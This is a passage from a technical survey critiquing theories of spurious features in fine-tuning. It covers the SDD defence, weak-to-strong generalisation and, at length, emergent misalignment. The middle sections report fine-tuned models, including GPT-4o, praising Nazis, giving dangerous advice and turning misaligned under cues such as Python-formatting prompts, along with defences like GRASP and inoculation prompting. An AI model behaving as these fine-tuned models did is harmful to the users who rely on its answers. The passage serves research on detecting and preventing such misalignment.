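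In Lin and colleagues' control dataset of digits, the extreme case of joint failure, all 32 patches had the same colour, and averaging did not help.

The model is motivated by a comparison between its features and the patches into which a vision transformer divides an image. This comparison makes the independence assumption harder to accept, because grass in a photograph covers many patches at once, and if the background is a beach instead, all of those patches change together.

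### An extension to language models

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SDD*, applied the same model to language models that someone fine-tunes on harmful examples. They wanted to explain why such fine-tuning undoes safety training, and to justify a defence in which it would ruin the model's general abilities as well. (SDD stands for "self-degraded defense".)

Their theory keeps the noise and orthogonality assumptions and adds one about extrapolation. Start from the original model, move to the fine-tuned one and continue in the same direction. They assume that somewhere along this line is a model that is nearly optimal for the new task. Its last layer and its feature selector, a list of ones and zeros marking which features a model uses, both equal

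(fine-tuned − λ × original) / (1 − λ)

for some λ between 0 and 1. Put the other way round, the fine-tuned model is a weighted average of the original and the near-optimal model, and λ measures how much of the original is left.

A selector made of ones and zeros cannot satisfy this in any interesting case:

| Original | Fine-tuned | Near-optimal | Near-optimal at λ = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
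| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −λ/(1 − λ) | −1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/(1 − λ) | 2 |

If fine-tuning adds or drops even one feature, the near-optimal selector contains a number other than 0 or 1, unless λ is 0. But when λ is 0, the near-optimal model is the fine-tuned one, and the assumption adds nothing. The obvious fix is to allow fractions in the fine-tuned selector and keep the other two selectors as ones and zeros, which is in effect what the proof by Chen and colleagues does.

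They then use Lin and colleagues' formula for weight averaging, with the feature counts of the original and near-optimal models, to bound the fine-tuned model's accuracy on any task. That formula assumes an equal mixture, λ = ½. They extend it to other values of λ by giving the unshared features of both models equal weight, but the correct weights are λ² for each unshared feature of the original model and (1 − λ)² for each unshared feature of the near-optimal model.

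The bound can fail. Suppose the original model has four core features and one spurious one, and the near-optimal model has 20 other features, all spurious for the task that measures accuracy. At p = 0.9, the bound is about 91 percent. With λ = 0.9, each original feature has weight 0.81 and each new one has weight 0.01. The core features alone give the correct class a score of 3.24, while a wrong class can score at most 1.01, so the fine-tuned model is always right, apart from noise.

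Chen and colleagues' second theorem states that general ability can fall after harmful fine-tuning if the near-optimal model has fewer core and more spurious features than the original. Their proof ends with an inequality that no feature counts can satisfy, because the side that is supposed to be smaller equals the other side plus terms that are never negative. The claim is still true for an equal mixture (λ = ½), where accuracy in the example above falls from 100 percent to about 91 percent.

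The inherited assumptions are also harder to defend for language models than for images. If the classes are the tokens a model can produce, then Llama 2, the main model in the experiments, has 32,000 classes and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so most of the required directions cannot be orthogonal. With 20 features and σ = 0.02, F(1/(σn))ᴷ is effectively zero. The theory also assumes that a model suited to harmful data relies on many features that are spurious for safety, but the paper does not measure this. The evidence for the defence comes from the experiments, which do not depend on these theorems.

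## Spurious traits learned while fine-tuning language models

The examples in a fine-tuning dataset often share traits besides the task, such as a tone, a political slant or a character, depending on who wrote them and why. If such a trait accompanies the task in every example, fine-tuning can teach the model both, and the trait can then appear when users ask about something else.

### Emergent misalignment

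In the best-known case, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on their dataset of 6,000 examples of insecure code, described earlier. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including praise for Nazis and dangerous medical advice. The researchers named this effect emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports the rate of such answers as 20 percent, or 65 percent when the question was worded like a coding task.

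Neither the teaching version of this dataset nor a control that answered the same requests with secure code produced broad misalignment on the standard test questions, so the insecure code alone could not explain the effect.

Other groups have reproduced emergent misalignment with different data. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced it by fine-tuning on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. They also produced it with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own answers instead of giving it examples to copy. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) produced it by fine-tuning on unpopular tastes in art and music, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos.

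The measured rates of misalignment are hard to compare across papers. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, point out that these rates depend on a small set of questions, the model that judges the answers and the thresholds for counting an answer as misaligned. Across 8 models and 13 datasets, they found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways.

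### Task and trait in one gradient

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues explain the effect with a causal graph. In it, the curator's intention influences both the task T and the trait S in the dataset, and this common cause is the only reason T and S are correlated. Fine-tuning passes both to the model, which then uses them in its answers.

They write the model's behaviour as an average over the personas it could adopt:

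P(answer | prompt) = sum over personas of P(answer | prompt, persona) × P(persona | prompt).

In a pretrained model, the weight of each persona, P(persona | prompt), depends on the prompt. For example, a child's question makes a teacher persona more likely. Fine-tuning on data with a single persona raises that persona's weight, and some researchers argue that this happens for every prompt. If the weight of a malicious persona that always answers harmfully rose from 0.001 to 0.2 across all prompts, at least a fifth of answers on any topic would be harmful.

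To find the trait in the weights, they use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common fine-tuning method that keeps each pretrained weight matrix fixed and trains a small addition to it, ΔW. They treat ΔW as proportional to the sum of the gradients from the N training examples, and split each gradient into two parts:

gᵢ = gᵢ(S) + gᵢ(T).

The first part pushes the model towards the trait, and the second contains everything else. The split is an assumption, and the sum is a simplification because real gradients change as the model learns.

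Three further assumptions make it possible to recover the trait:

1. **The trait is coherent.** Its part of each gradient is αᵢ·uvᵀ, where u and v are fixed vectors of length 1 and αᵢ is a positive number with average α. The vector v is the pattern in the layer's input that sets off the trait, and u is the resulting change in the layer's output. Only the strength αᵢ varies between examples.
2. **The task is complex.** Its part of each gradient is a fixed matrix M plus independent noise with mean zero and bounded variance τ². M spreads its strength about equally over r directions, so no single direction holds more than 1/√r of its size ‖M‖. Writing insecure code, for instance, includes database attacks, buffer overflows and passwords left in the code.
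3. **Spurious means surprising.** The trait's average strength α is much larger than both ‖M‖ and τ/√N.

### Recovering the trait's direction

Let u₁ and v₁ be the output and input directions in which ΔW is strongest, known as its top singular vectors. Theorem 1 states that

|u₁·u| × |v₁·v| ≥ 1 − 2‖M‖/(α√r) − O(τ/(α√N)).

The proof compares the strength of ΔW along the trait's pair of directions, u and v, with its strength along its strongest pair, u₁ and v₁. Ignoring noise, the strength per example along u and v is at least α − ‖M‖/√r, because the trait contributes α and the task can cancel at most ‖M‖/√r of it. The strength along u₁ and v₁ must be at least as large, and the task can supply at most ‖M‖/√r of it. The trait must supply the rest, which it can do only if u₁ and v₁ are close to u and v.

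Suppose the task-to-trait ratio ‖M‖/α is 0.2 and the task rank r is 16. Ignoring sampling error, the bound is 1 − 0.4/4 = 0.9, so each recovered vector is within about 26 degrees of the true one. More data would reduce the sampling error but would not raise the bound above 0.9.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also prove a version for traits with several directions, and it gives a much better guarantee even for traits with only one. The sine of each angle is at most ε/(1 − ε), where ε = ‖M‖/(α√r). In the example, ε is 0.05, so the angle is at most about 3 degrees.

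| Task-to-trait ratio | Task rank | Bound in Theorem 1 | Largest angle in the general version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 16 | 0.90 | 3° |
| 0.2 | 4 | 0.80 | 6° |
| 1 | 16 | 0.50 | 19° |
| 2 | 16 | 0 | No limit |

In the third row, the task gradient is as large as the trait gradient, which violates the third assumption, but the recovered direction is still fairly accurate. The trait only has to be clearly stronger than any single direction of the task.

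### Blocking the trait without deleting it

Their method, GRASP, fine-tunes the model twice. The first run is ordinary and serves only to find u₁ and v₁ for each matrix. The second starts again from the pretrained model and subtracts from every gradient G its component along those directions, replacing it with

G − (u₁ᵀGv₁)·u₁v₁ᵀ.

With plain gradient descent, fine-tuning leaves the pretrained weights' component along u₁v₁ᵀ exactly as it was. The experiments used a variant of Adam, so some of the blocked component could return. In one trained model, the average share of ΔW along the blocked direction was 0.015, compared with 0.718 after ordinary fine-tuning.

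By Theorem 2, the projection removes nearly all of the trait's gradient and at most a fraction of order 1/√r of the task's. With r = 16, the part removed from the task's gradient could be a quarter of the size of M.

The proof of Theorem 2 has a gap. It assumes that a product of 0.9 in Theorem 1 leaves about a tenth of the trait's gradient, but the remainder is √(1 − 0.9²), or 0.44, of the original size. The angles from the general version reduce this to at most 0.07, so the theorem's conclusion still holds.

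The main alternative is to delete the concept itself. Casademunt and colleagues (2025) proposed concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which identifies directions in the model's activations that represent an unwanted concept and removes them throughout fine-tuning. CAFT requires someone to know which concept to look for. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also object that the model may need the concept for the task. For example, a model can hardly write exploitable code without representing what an attacker would do.

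*Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) reports that blocking concepts related to artefacts in the data improved a clinical model's predictions, while blocking the same number of concepts related to mortality made them worse.

GRASP avoids choosing a concept in advance, but it cannot remove a trait that the model already had before fine-tuning.

### Three experiments

The first experiment fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter coding model on the insecure code. The judges scored 100 answers to each of eight general questions, and task performance was the share of 1,000 new coding requests that the model answered with vulnerable code. The model scored 39.9 percent on the task before fine-tuning. All figures are percentages:

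| Method | Misaligned, incoherent answers excluded | Misaligned, all answers | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0 | 59.1 | 93.9 |
| CAFT, principal components | 0.5 | – | 84.8 |
| CAFT, sparse autoencoder | 2.4 | – | 87.3 |
| Gradient projection with labels, 1 pass through the data | 0.6 | 1.0 | 78.8 |
| Gradient projection with labels, 2 passes | 3.3 | 9.8 | 93.6 |
| GRASP, 2 passes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 86.2 |
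| GRASP, 3 passes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 92.3 |

(A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations down into many features, few of which are active at once.)

The two figures for ordinary fine-tuning differ so much because the stricter test discards incoherent answers, and 4.0 percent is more meaningful. GRASP did slightly worse on the task than the second CAFT method after two passes and clearly better after three. The labelled version blocked a direction computed from answers a judge had marked aligned or misaligned. With more training, misalignment returned in this version, apparently because the model learned to express the persona through other directions.

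A result of zero in 800 answers is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4 percent, even if the answers are independent. A bigger concern is that the test used only standard questions. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o models on data that was 20 percent insecure code and otherwise harmless conversations. The models gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4 percent of the time, but the rate was 22.3 percent when a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, asked for answers formatted as a Python string. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues did not test GRASP with such cues.

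In the second experiment, they fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 7,049 conversations containing subtly bad medical advice. GRASP cut coherent misaligned answers to general questions from 2.7 to 0.5 percent, or from roughly 22 answers to 4. The task was to keep giving subtly bad medical advice, which a judge scored from 0 to 5. GRASP and ordinary fine-tuning both scored 2.28. Deleting the recovered direction from the activations during training scored higher, at 2.85, but left 1.3 percent of answers misaligned. Deleting it only when the model was in use cut misalignment to 0.3 percent, but the task score fell to 1.18 and the model refused many more questions.

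The third experiment used human-written text. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on 3,407 Reddit documents about personal finance, 70 percent of them right-leaning, and then asked it about subjects such as healthcare, immigration and gun control. A judge scored its answers 0 for left-leaning, 1 for right-leaning and 0.5 for neutral or mixed.

| Model | Political score | Quality of financial advice (0–5) |
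|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.336 | 1.69 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.473 | 0.77 |
| Direction deleted during training | 0.459 | 0.87 |
| Direction deleted in use | 0.416 | 0.82 |
| GRASP | 0.397 | 0.99 |

GRASP removed more than half of the rightward drift. It also led to better financial performance than ordinary fine-tuning, which the paper describes as an improvement, but the model gave much better advice before any fine-tuning. The political score is ambiguous, because replacing left-leaning answers with neutral ones would move it towards 0.5 without any right-wing answers. However, one printed example does show partisanship. When asked about the role of government, the ordinarily fine-tuned model produced a complaint that legislators were forcing Americans into socialism.

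### Spurious traits that are not surprising

The argument for the third assumption is that the loss on each example is roughly the loss for the task plus the loss for the trait given the task. If the pretrained model assigns the trait a low probability in that context, the second term and its gradient are large. For example, the model assigns a low probability to a malicious programmer answering an ordinary coding request with insecure code, but the same code is unsurprising when a teacher has asked for insecure examples.

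Experiments by Tan and colleagues support the link between surprise and learning. They fine-tuned models on answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. When a system prompt in the training data said that the model always spoke Spanish, the model learned to write in capitals but still answered in English once they removed the prompt. They call adding such a prompt during training inoculation prompting. When they fine-tuned models on insecure code, the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment, while an irrelevant prompt did not.

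In a more direct test, researchers first taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation against Spanish. A similar association between a character called Alice and capital letters worked less well. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) also cites a finding that prompts that bring out a trait more strongly are better at preventing it.

However, a trait can be spurious without being surprising. A model that already associates cows with grass would receive little gradient from another thousand pictures of the two together, so the third assumption would fail. The same goes for a feature inherited from pretraining, such as the yellow square on ImageNet's dogs.

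Gilligan-Lee and colleagues regard this as a strength, because the theorem makes no claim about a trait that is not "spuriously dominant". But every non-zero ΔW has a strongest direction, whether or not that direction belongs to a trait. Suppose the trait has strength 0.2 and a task gradient of size 1 is spread evenly over 16 directions, orthogonal to each other and to the trait's direction. Each task direction then has strength 0.25, so GRASP would block part of the task instead of the trait. The user may also want a surprising property, such as a new output format that every answer must follow.

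They recommend inspecting the recovered direction and checking that ΔW is much stronger along it than along the next one. The ratio of the two strengths averaged 2.3 for the medical data and 2.8 for the financial data. But a simple task could produce a similar gap, and they report no comparison with a dataset that lacks a spurious trait, such as the secure code.

One test counts against part of their argument, the suggestion that safety training makes a harmful persona more surprising and so strengthens its gradient. Wang and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o that had no safety training and fine-tuned it on incorrect advice. It became about as misaligned as the ordinary version did. When they used reinforcement learning, the models without safety training became more misaligned than those with it.

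Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) measured gradients directly in *An Emergent Mirage* and found them larger on risky financial advice than on safe advice. This fits the assumption, but their original safe answers were much longer, which may have affected the comparison.

### Other explanations of emergent misalignment

Wang and colleagues found the best evidence that a persona contributes to misalignment in fine-tuned models. They used a sparse autoencoder to identify a "toxic persona" feature that is most active on the speech of morally questionable characters. Strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

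Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the effect is ordinary generalisation from similar examples. They used the model's activations before fine-tuning to measure how close each test prompt was to the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model gave more harmful answers to closer prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. This figure somewhat overstates the relationship, because they averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the best layer for each model. The result is still evidence against the claim that fine-tuning raises the persona's weight equally for every prompt.

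They also found no single misalignment direction shared across datasets. Removing a model's own misalignment direction reduced its rate of misaligned answers from 4.48 to 1.30 percent, but removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code raised the rate to 15.28 percent. GRASP computes a new direction for each dataset, so it does not depend on a shared one.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes a third explanation, that narrow fine-tuning erodes the alignment a model learned earlier. This cannot be the full explanation, given how misaligned the models without safety training became. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) describes a fourth, from Soligo and colleagues, that becoming misaligned in general takes a smaller change to the weights than becoming misaligned on one task only. This resembles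 the margin arguments for image classifiers, in which a classifier favors a spurious feature because it allows smaller weights.

Newer results complicate the teaching control, which Gilligan-Lee and colleagues cite in support of their theory. Dubiński and colleagues repeated it with GPT-4.1 and again found almost no misalignment on the standard questions. But when they presented the same questions as material for a class, 7.1 percent of the answers were misaligned. The rate was near zero for a model trained on secure code and 0.3 percent for GPT-4o trained on the teaching data. At least in GPT-4.1, the teaching context seems to have tied the bad behaviour to a cue instead of preventing it.

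Inoculation has the same weakness. GPT-4.1 models inoculated against insecure code gave misaligned answers under harmless system prompts, including an instruction to be a direct, honest assistant.

Evidence on reversing the effect is mixed too. Wang and colleagues removed nearly all measured misalignment with 120 examples of secure code. Rao and colleagues at first saw a similarly fast recovery after about 40 examples of safe financial advice, but the recovery largely disappeared once they matched the lengths of the safe and risky answers.

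Kaczér and colleagues compared five ways to prevent emergent misalignment during training. A penalty for departing from the original model's predictions worked, but it made some harmless new tasks harder to learn. The best overall method mixed in ordinary instruction data, using examples to which an aligned model assigned much higher probability than misaligned models did. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues did not compare GRASP with any of the five methods.

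## Fine-tuning on labels from a weaker model

When labels are scarce, developers can fine-tune a strong pretrained student on labels from a weaker teacher. The student often becomes more accurate than the teacher. Burns and colleagues introduced this effect in 2023 and called it weak-to-strong generalisation. Researchers are interested in it partly because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

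Whether the student improves on the teacher depends on the kind of mistakes the teacher makes. Suppose a teacher mislabels a random 10 percent of the cow and camel pictures. Shape still matches the labels 90 percent of the time on every background, so a student that cannot memorise individual pictures will learn shape and become more accurate than its teacher. Now suppose a second teacher uses only the background, as in the earlier example, so it mislabels only the 5 percent of pictures that are exceptions. Although this teacher makes half as many mistakes, its student will probably learn to use the background too.

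In *Virtues and Pitfalls of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lei gives two reasons why a student can outperform its teacher. The student may have knowledge that the teacher lacks, or it may use the same knowledge more efficiently. Dong, Li and colleagues developed a theory of the second reason in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, and Liu and colleagues extended that theory to spurious correlations.

### A regression model with two groups

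In their model, the label is a weighted sum of d core features plus noise of variance σ_y². The core features are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. A few further group features mark whether an example is typical. Their mean is 0 in the majority group and μ in the minority group, with variance σ_ξ² in both. The minority group makes up

- a share η_ℓ of the n labelled examples that train the teacher
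- a share η_u of the N unlabelled examples that the teacher labels for the student
- a share η_t of the test data, where ½ means a balanced test set and 1 means minority examples only.

Both models have fixed representations and fit only a linear layer, by least squares without a penalty. The teacher's representation contains the d core features and their products with p_T − 1 combinations of the group features, for a total of p_T·d features. These products stand for the background, since a typical cow is on grass and a typical camel is on sand. The student's representation has the same form, with p_S ≤ p_T in place of p_T.

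The core features are in both representations, so either model would learn the correct rule from unlimited correct labels. The teacher's errors come entirely from having too few labelled examples. This fits the earlier result that unregularised regression learns no spurious correlation on average.

### The two errors

Let γ = d/n, and let R be the squared distance between the two groups' averages in the teacher's group features, divided by σ_ξ². Liu and colleagues give the teacher's expected squared error, beyond the unavoidable label noise, as

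σ_y²γ·[p_T + (η_t − η_ℓ)²R].

The first term comes from label noise and grows with the size of the teacher's representation. The second grows with the squared gap between the test and labelled proportions.

With plenty of unlabelled data, the student's error is

σ_y²γ·[1 + ‖Ξ‖² + ‖(η_u − η_ℓ)μ_T + (η_t − η_u)Ξμ_S‖²/σ_ξ²].

Here μ_T and μ_S are the differences between the groups' average group features in each model. The matrix Ξ holds the inner products between the teacher's group directions and the student's, and ‖Ξ‖² is the sum of its squared entries, between 0 and p_S − 1. If the two models share no group directions, the bracket shrinks to 1 + (η_u − η_ℓ)²R.

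The student's label-noise term is then 1 instead of p_T because the student can't represent the teacher's errors along the teacher's own group directions, so those errors average out. A student with as many features as its teacher can therefore still gain. The student's dimension p_S matters only when unlabelled data are limited, through an extra term proportional to d/N.

The remaining term depends on the mix of groups in the unlabelled data, over which the student averages the teacher's errors. A regression line is most accurate near the average of the data it was fitted to, and its error grows with distance from that average. The teacher is likewise most reliable at the labelled mix of groups, so the student does best when η_u equals η_ℓ, even if both are far from the test proportion.

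### A worked case and a correction

Take 100 core features, 10,000 labelled examples and label noise of variance 1, so that σ_y²γ = 0.01. Let p_T = p_S = 2 and R = 10, with a balanced test set, unlimited unlabelled data and no shared group directions. The student's group feature has the same average in both groups. The errors below are in units of 0.01:

| Minority share, labelled | Minority share, unlabelled | Teacher (published formula) | Student (published formula) | Teacher (corrected) | Student (corrected) |
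|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 4.03 | 1.00 | 4.75 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 50% | 4.03 | 3.03 | 4.75 | 2.37 |
| 50% | 5% | 2.00 | 3.03 | 2.00 | 1.58 |
| 50% | 50% | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

By the published formulas, the student in the third row does worse than its teacher, although the teacher learned from balanced data.

However, those formulas contain a mistake. A balanced test set is half majority and half minority, so a model's error on it must be halfway between its errors on the two groups. For η_ℓ = ½, the published formula adds 0.25R to the teacher's error on each group but nothing to its error on the balanced set. The proof uses η² in the covariance of the group features where a mixture of two groups gives η. (The simulations by Liu and colleagues agree with the published formula, as they would if every example's group features came from a single Gaussian with mean ημ.)

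With the right covariance, the brackets for this case become

- teacher: p_T + (η_t − η_ℓ)(1 − 2η_ℓ)R / (1 + η_ℓ(1 − η_ℓ)R)
- student: 1 + (η_u − η_ℓ)²R / (1 + η_ℓ(1 − η_ℓ)R).

The student's error still grows with the squared gap between η_u and η_ℓ, so the main qualitative result holds. But the student no longer fails in the third row, or in Liu and colleagues' own example of failure, where η_ℓ = 0.4, η_u = 0.1 and the groups are widely separated. If the models share no group directions, the corrected student always beats its teacher on a balanced test set and on the minority group. It can still do worse on the majority group, as in the second row, where its error on that group is 2.37 and the teacher's is 1.69.

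Shared directions can make the student worse than its teacher even when the proportions match (η_u = η_ℓ), which contradicts the claim that the student always gains in that case. Suppose the teacher's group feature has the same average in both groups, and the student's group feature is an equal mix of that feature and one that separates the groups. If the squared separation is 40 times the noise variance and η_u = η_ℓ = 0.05, the teacher's error on a balanced test set is 2. The student's error is 3.5 by the published formula and 2.3 by the corrected one. The student does worse because it fits some of the teacher's random error with a feature that shifts between the groups.

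### Which assumptions matter

One part of the theory needs neither Gaussian features nor a high-dimensional limit. Least squares projects the teacher's labels onto the functions that the student can represent. If the correct rule is one of those functions, this projection cannot move the labels further from it. With squared error and unlimited unlabelled data, the student therefore does at least as well as its teacher on the distribution that the data came from, whatever mistakes the teacher makes. The student's error is lower than the teacher's by the average squared disagreement between the two models. *Trust Functions* (2026) credits Charikar and colleagues (2024) with describing weak-to-strong gains in terms of this kind of misfit.

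So a student can do worse than its teacher only if one of these conditions fails or the test distribution differs from that of the unlabelled data. Classification normally uses a different loss, which breaks the first condition.

The exact error formulas let d, n and N grow together in fixed proportions, but their proof also treats the sampling error in a large covariance matrix as negligible, which is accurate only for small γ. For a model with only core features, the formula gives an error of γ, while the standard least-squares result is γ/(1 − γ). The two differ by 1 percent at γ = 0.01, but at γ = 0.5 the true error is twice the formula's. The formulas are therefore best treated as approximations for a teacher with many more labelled examples than features.

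The most restrictive assumption is that the teacher errs only through lack of data, so doubling n halves every error in the table. A teacher that relies on the background because the core feature is noisy would keep doing so no matter how many examples it had. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), another analysis of linear regression, separates the two kinds of error. A student can filter out much of the teacher's variance, but information missing from the teacher's representation limits how well the student can perform.

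### Experiments on image networks

Liu and colleagues tested ten teacher–student pairs drawn from five pretrained image networks, training only the last layer. They used Waterbirds and three other datasets. In BFFHQ, the task is to classify faces as young or old, and gender is the spurious feature. BG-COCO shows cats mostly indoors and dogs mostly outdoors. ImageNet-9 has nine kinds of object with matching backgrounds. Minority examples make up 5 percent of the original training sets for Waterbirds and BG-COCO, 0.5 percent for BFFHQ and none for ImageNet-9. The test sets were balanced.

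The table counts the pairs that changed in the predicted direction when the minority share of the unlabelled data rose. The teacher's labelled data stayed the same, so a smaller gain means a less accurate student.

| Dataset | Balanced teacher: average gain rose | Balanced teacher: worst-group gain rose | Biased teacher: average gain fell | Biased teacher: worst-group gain fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
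| Waterbirds | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| BFFHQ | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| BG-COCO | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| ImageNet-9 | 7 of 10 | – | 9 of 10 | – |

Surprisingly, the last two columns show that if the teacher learned from biased data, giving the student balanced pictures usually made the student worse, even on the worst group.

These results fit the theory, but they also have a simpler explanation. A teacher that relies on the background mislabels more pictures in a balanced set than in a natural one, so balancing the pictures gives the student worse labels. With a balanced teacher, adding minority pictures weakens the spurious correlation in the student's own training data, which should help under almost any theory. A better test would train the biased teacher on far more data with the same imbalance, which would reduce errors due to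 limited data but not those due to real reliance on the background.

### Retraining on confident examples

As a remedy, Liu and colleagues propose fine-tuning the student on the teacher's labels as usual, then retraining it on the unlabelled examples on which it is most confident. They also replace the usual cross-entropy loss with generalised cross-entropy, (1 − π^q)/q, where π is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's label. This multiplies each example's gradient by π^q. With q = 0.7, an example whose label the student gives a probability of only 1 percent has 4 percent of its usual influence.

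The method improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 combinations of dataset, model pair and setting. The table gives mean improvements relative to the accuracy of ordinary weak-to-strong fine-tuning, so a rise from 50 to 55 percent would count as 10 percent:

| Dataset | Balanced teacher, biased unlabelled data: average | Same setting: worst group | Biased teacher, balanced unlabelled data: average | Same setting: worst group |
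|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 6.3% | 10.1% | 7.7% | 32.2% |
| BFFHQ | 5.5% | 4.1% | 3.1% | 3.6% |
| BG-COCO | 10.5% | 11.8% | 4.5% | 3.7% |
| ImageNet-9 | 12.2% | – | 11.2% | – |

With a biased teacher, the confident examples came almost entirely from the majority group, and nearly all had correct labels. Dropping minority pictures helped the minority group, presumably because the teacher had mislabelled so many of them. Selection mattered most in this setting. On Waterbirds, retraining on all the unlabelled data rather than only the confident examples lowered worst-group accuracy by 8.6 points, while returning to the usual loss lowered it by 2.4.

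The method trains without group labels, but choosing its settings can still depend on group information. Liu and colleagues searched over q and the fraction of examples to keep, taking any validation data they needed from the balanced test pool. They also capped the fraction at 60 percent when the teacher was biased and the unlabelled data balanced, so a user would have to know which of the two datasets was imbalanced. Someone with a balanced, labelled validation set could also retrain the student's last layer on it, as Kirichenko and colleagues did with their networks.

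### Related tests

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) studied differences between the teacher's and student's training data more generally. They found that the student was often worse than its weak supervisors. This supports the idea that a mismatch between the two datasets does harm, but it does not test the formula for group proportions. Their method, RAVEN, learns during training how to combine several weak models.

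*Prediction-Powered Semi-Supervised Learning with Online Power Tuning* (2025) studies a teacher with a lasting bias. In a synthetic regression, the teacher's labels were exact for one group and off by a constant for the other. A student trained with these labels did well on the first group but did worse on the second than a model trained only on the small set of true labels. The paper's method adjusts the weight given to the teacher's labels, and the best weight was smaller for more biased teachers. *Trust Functions* tries to learn which individual labels to trust.
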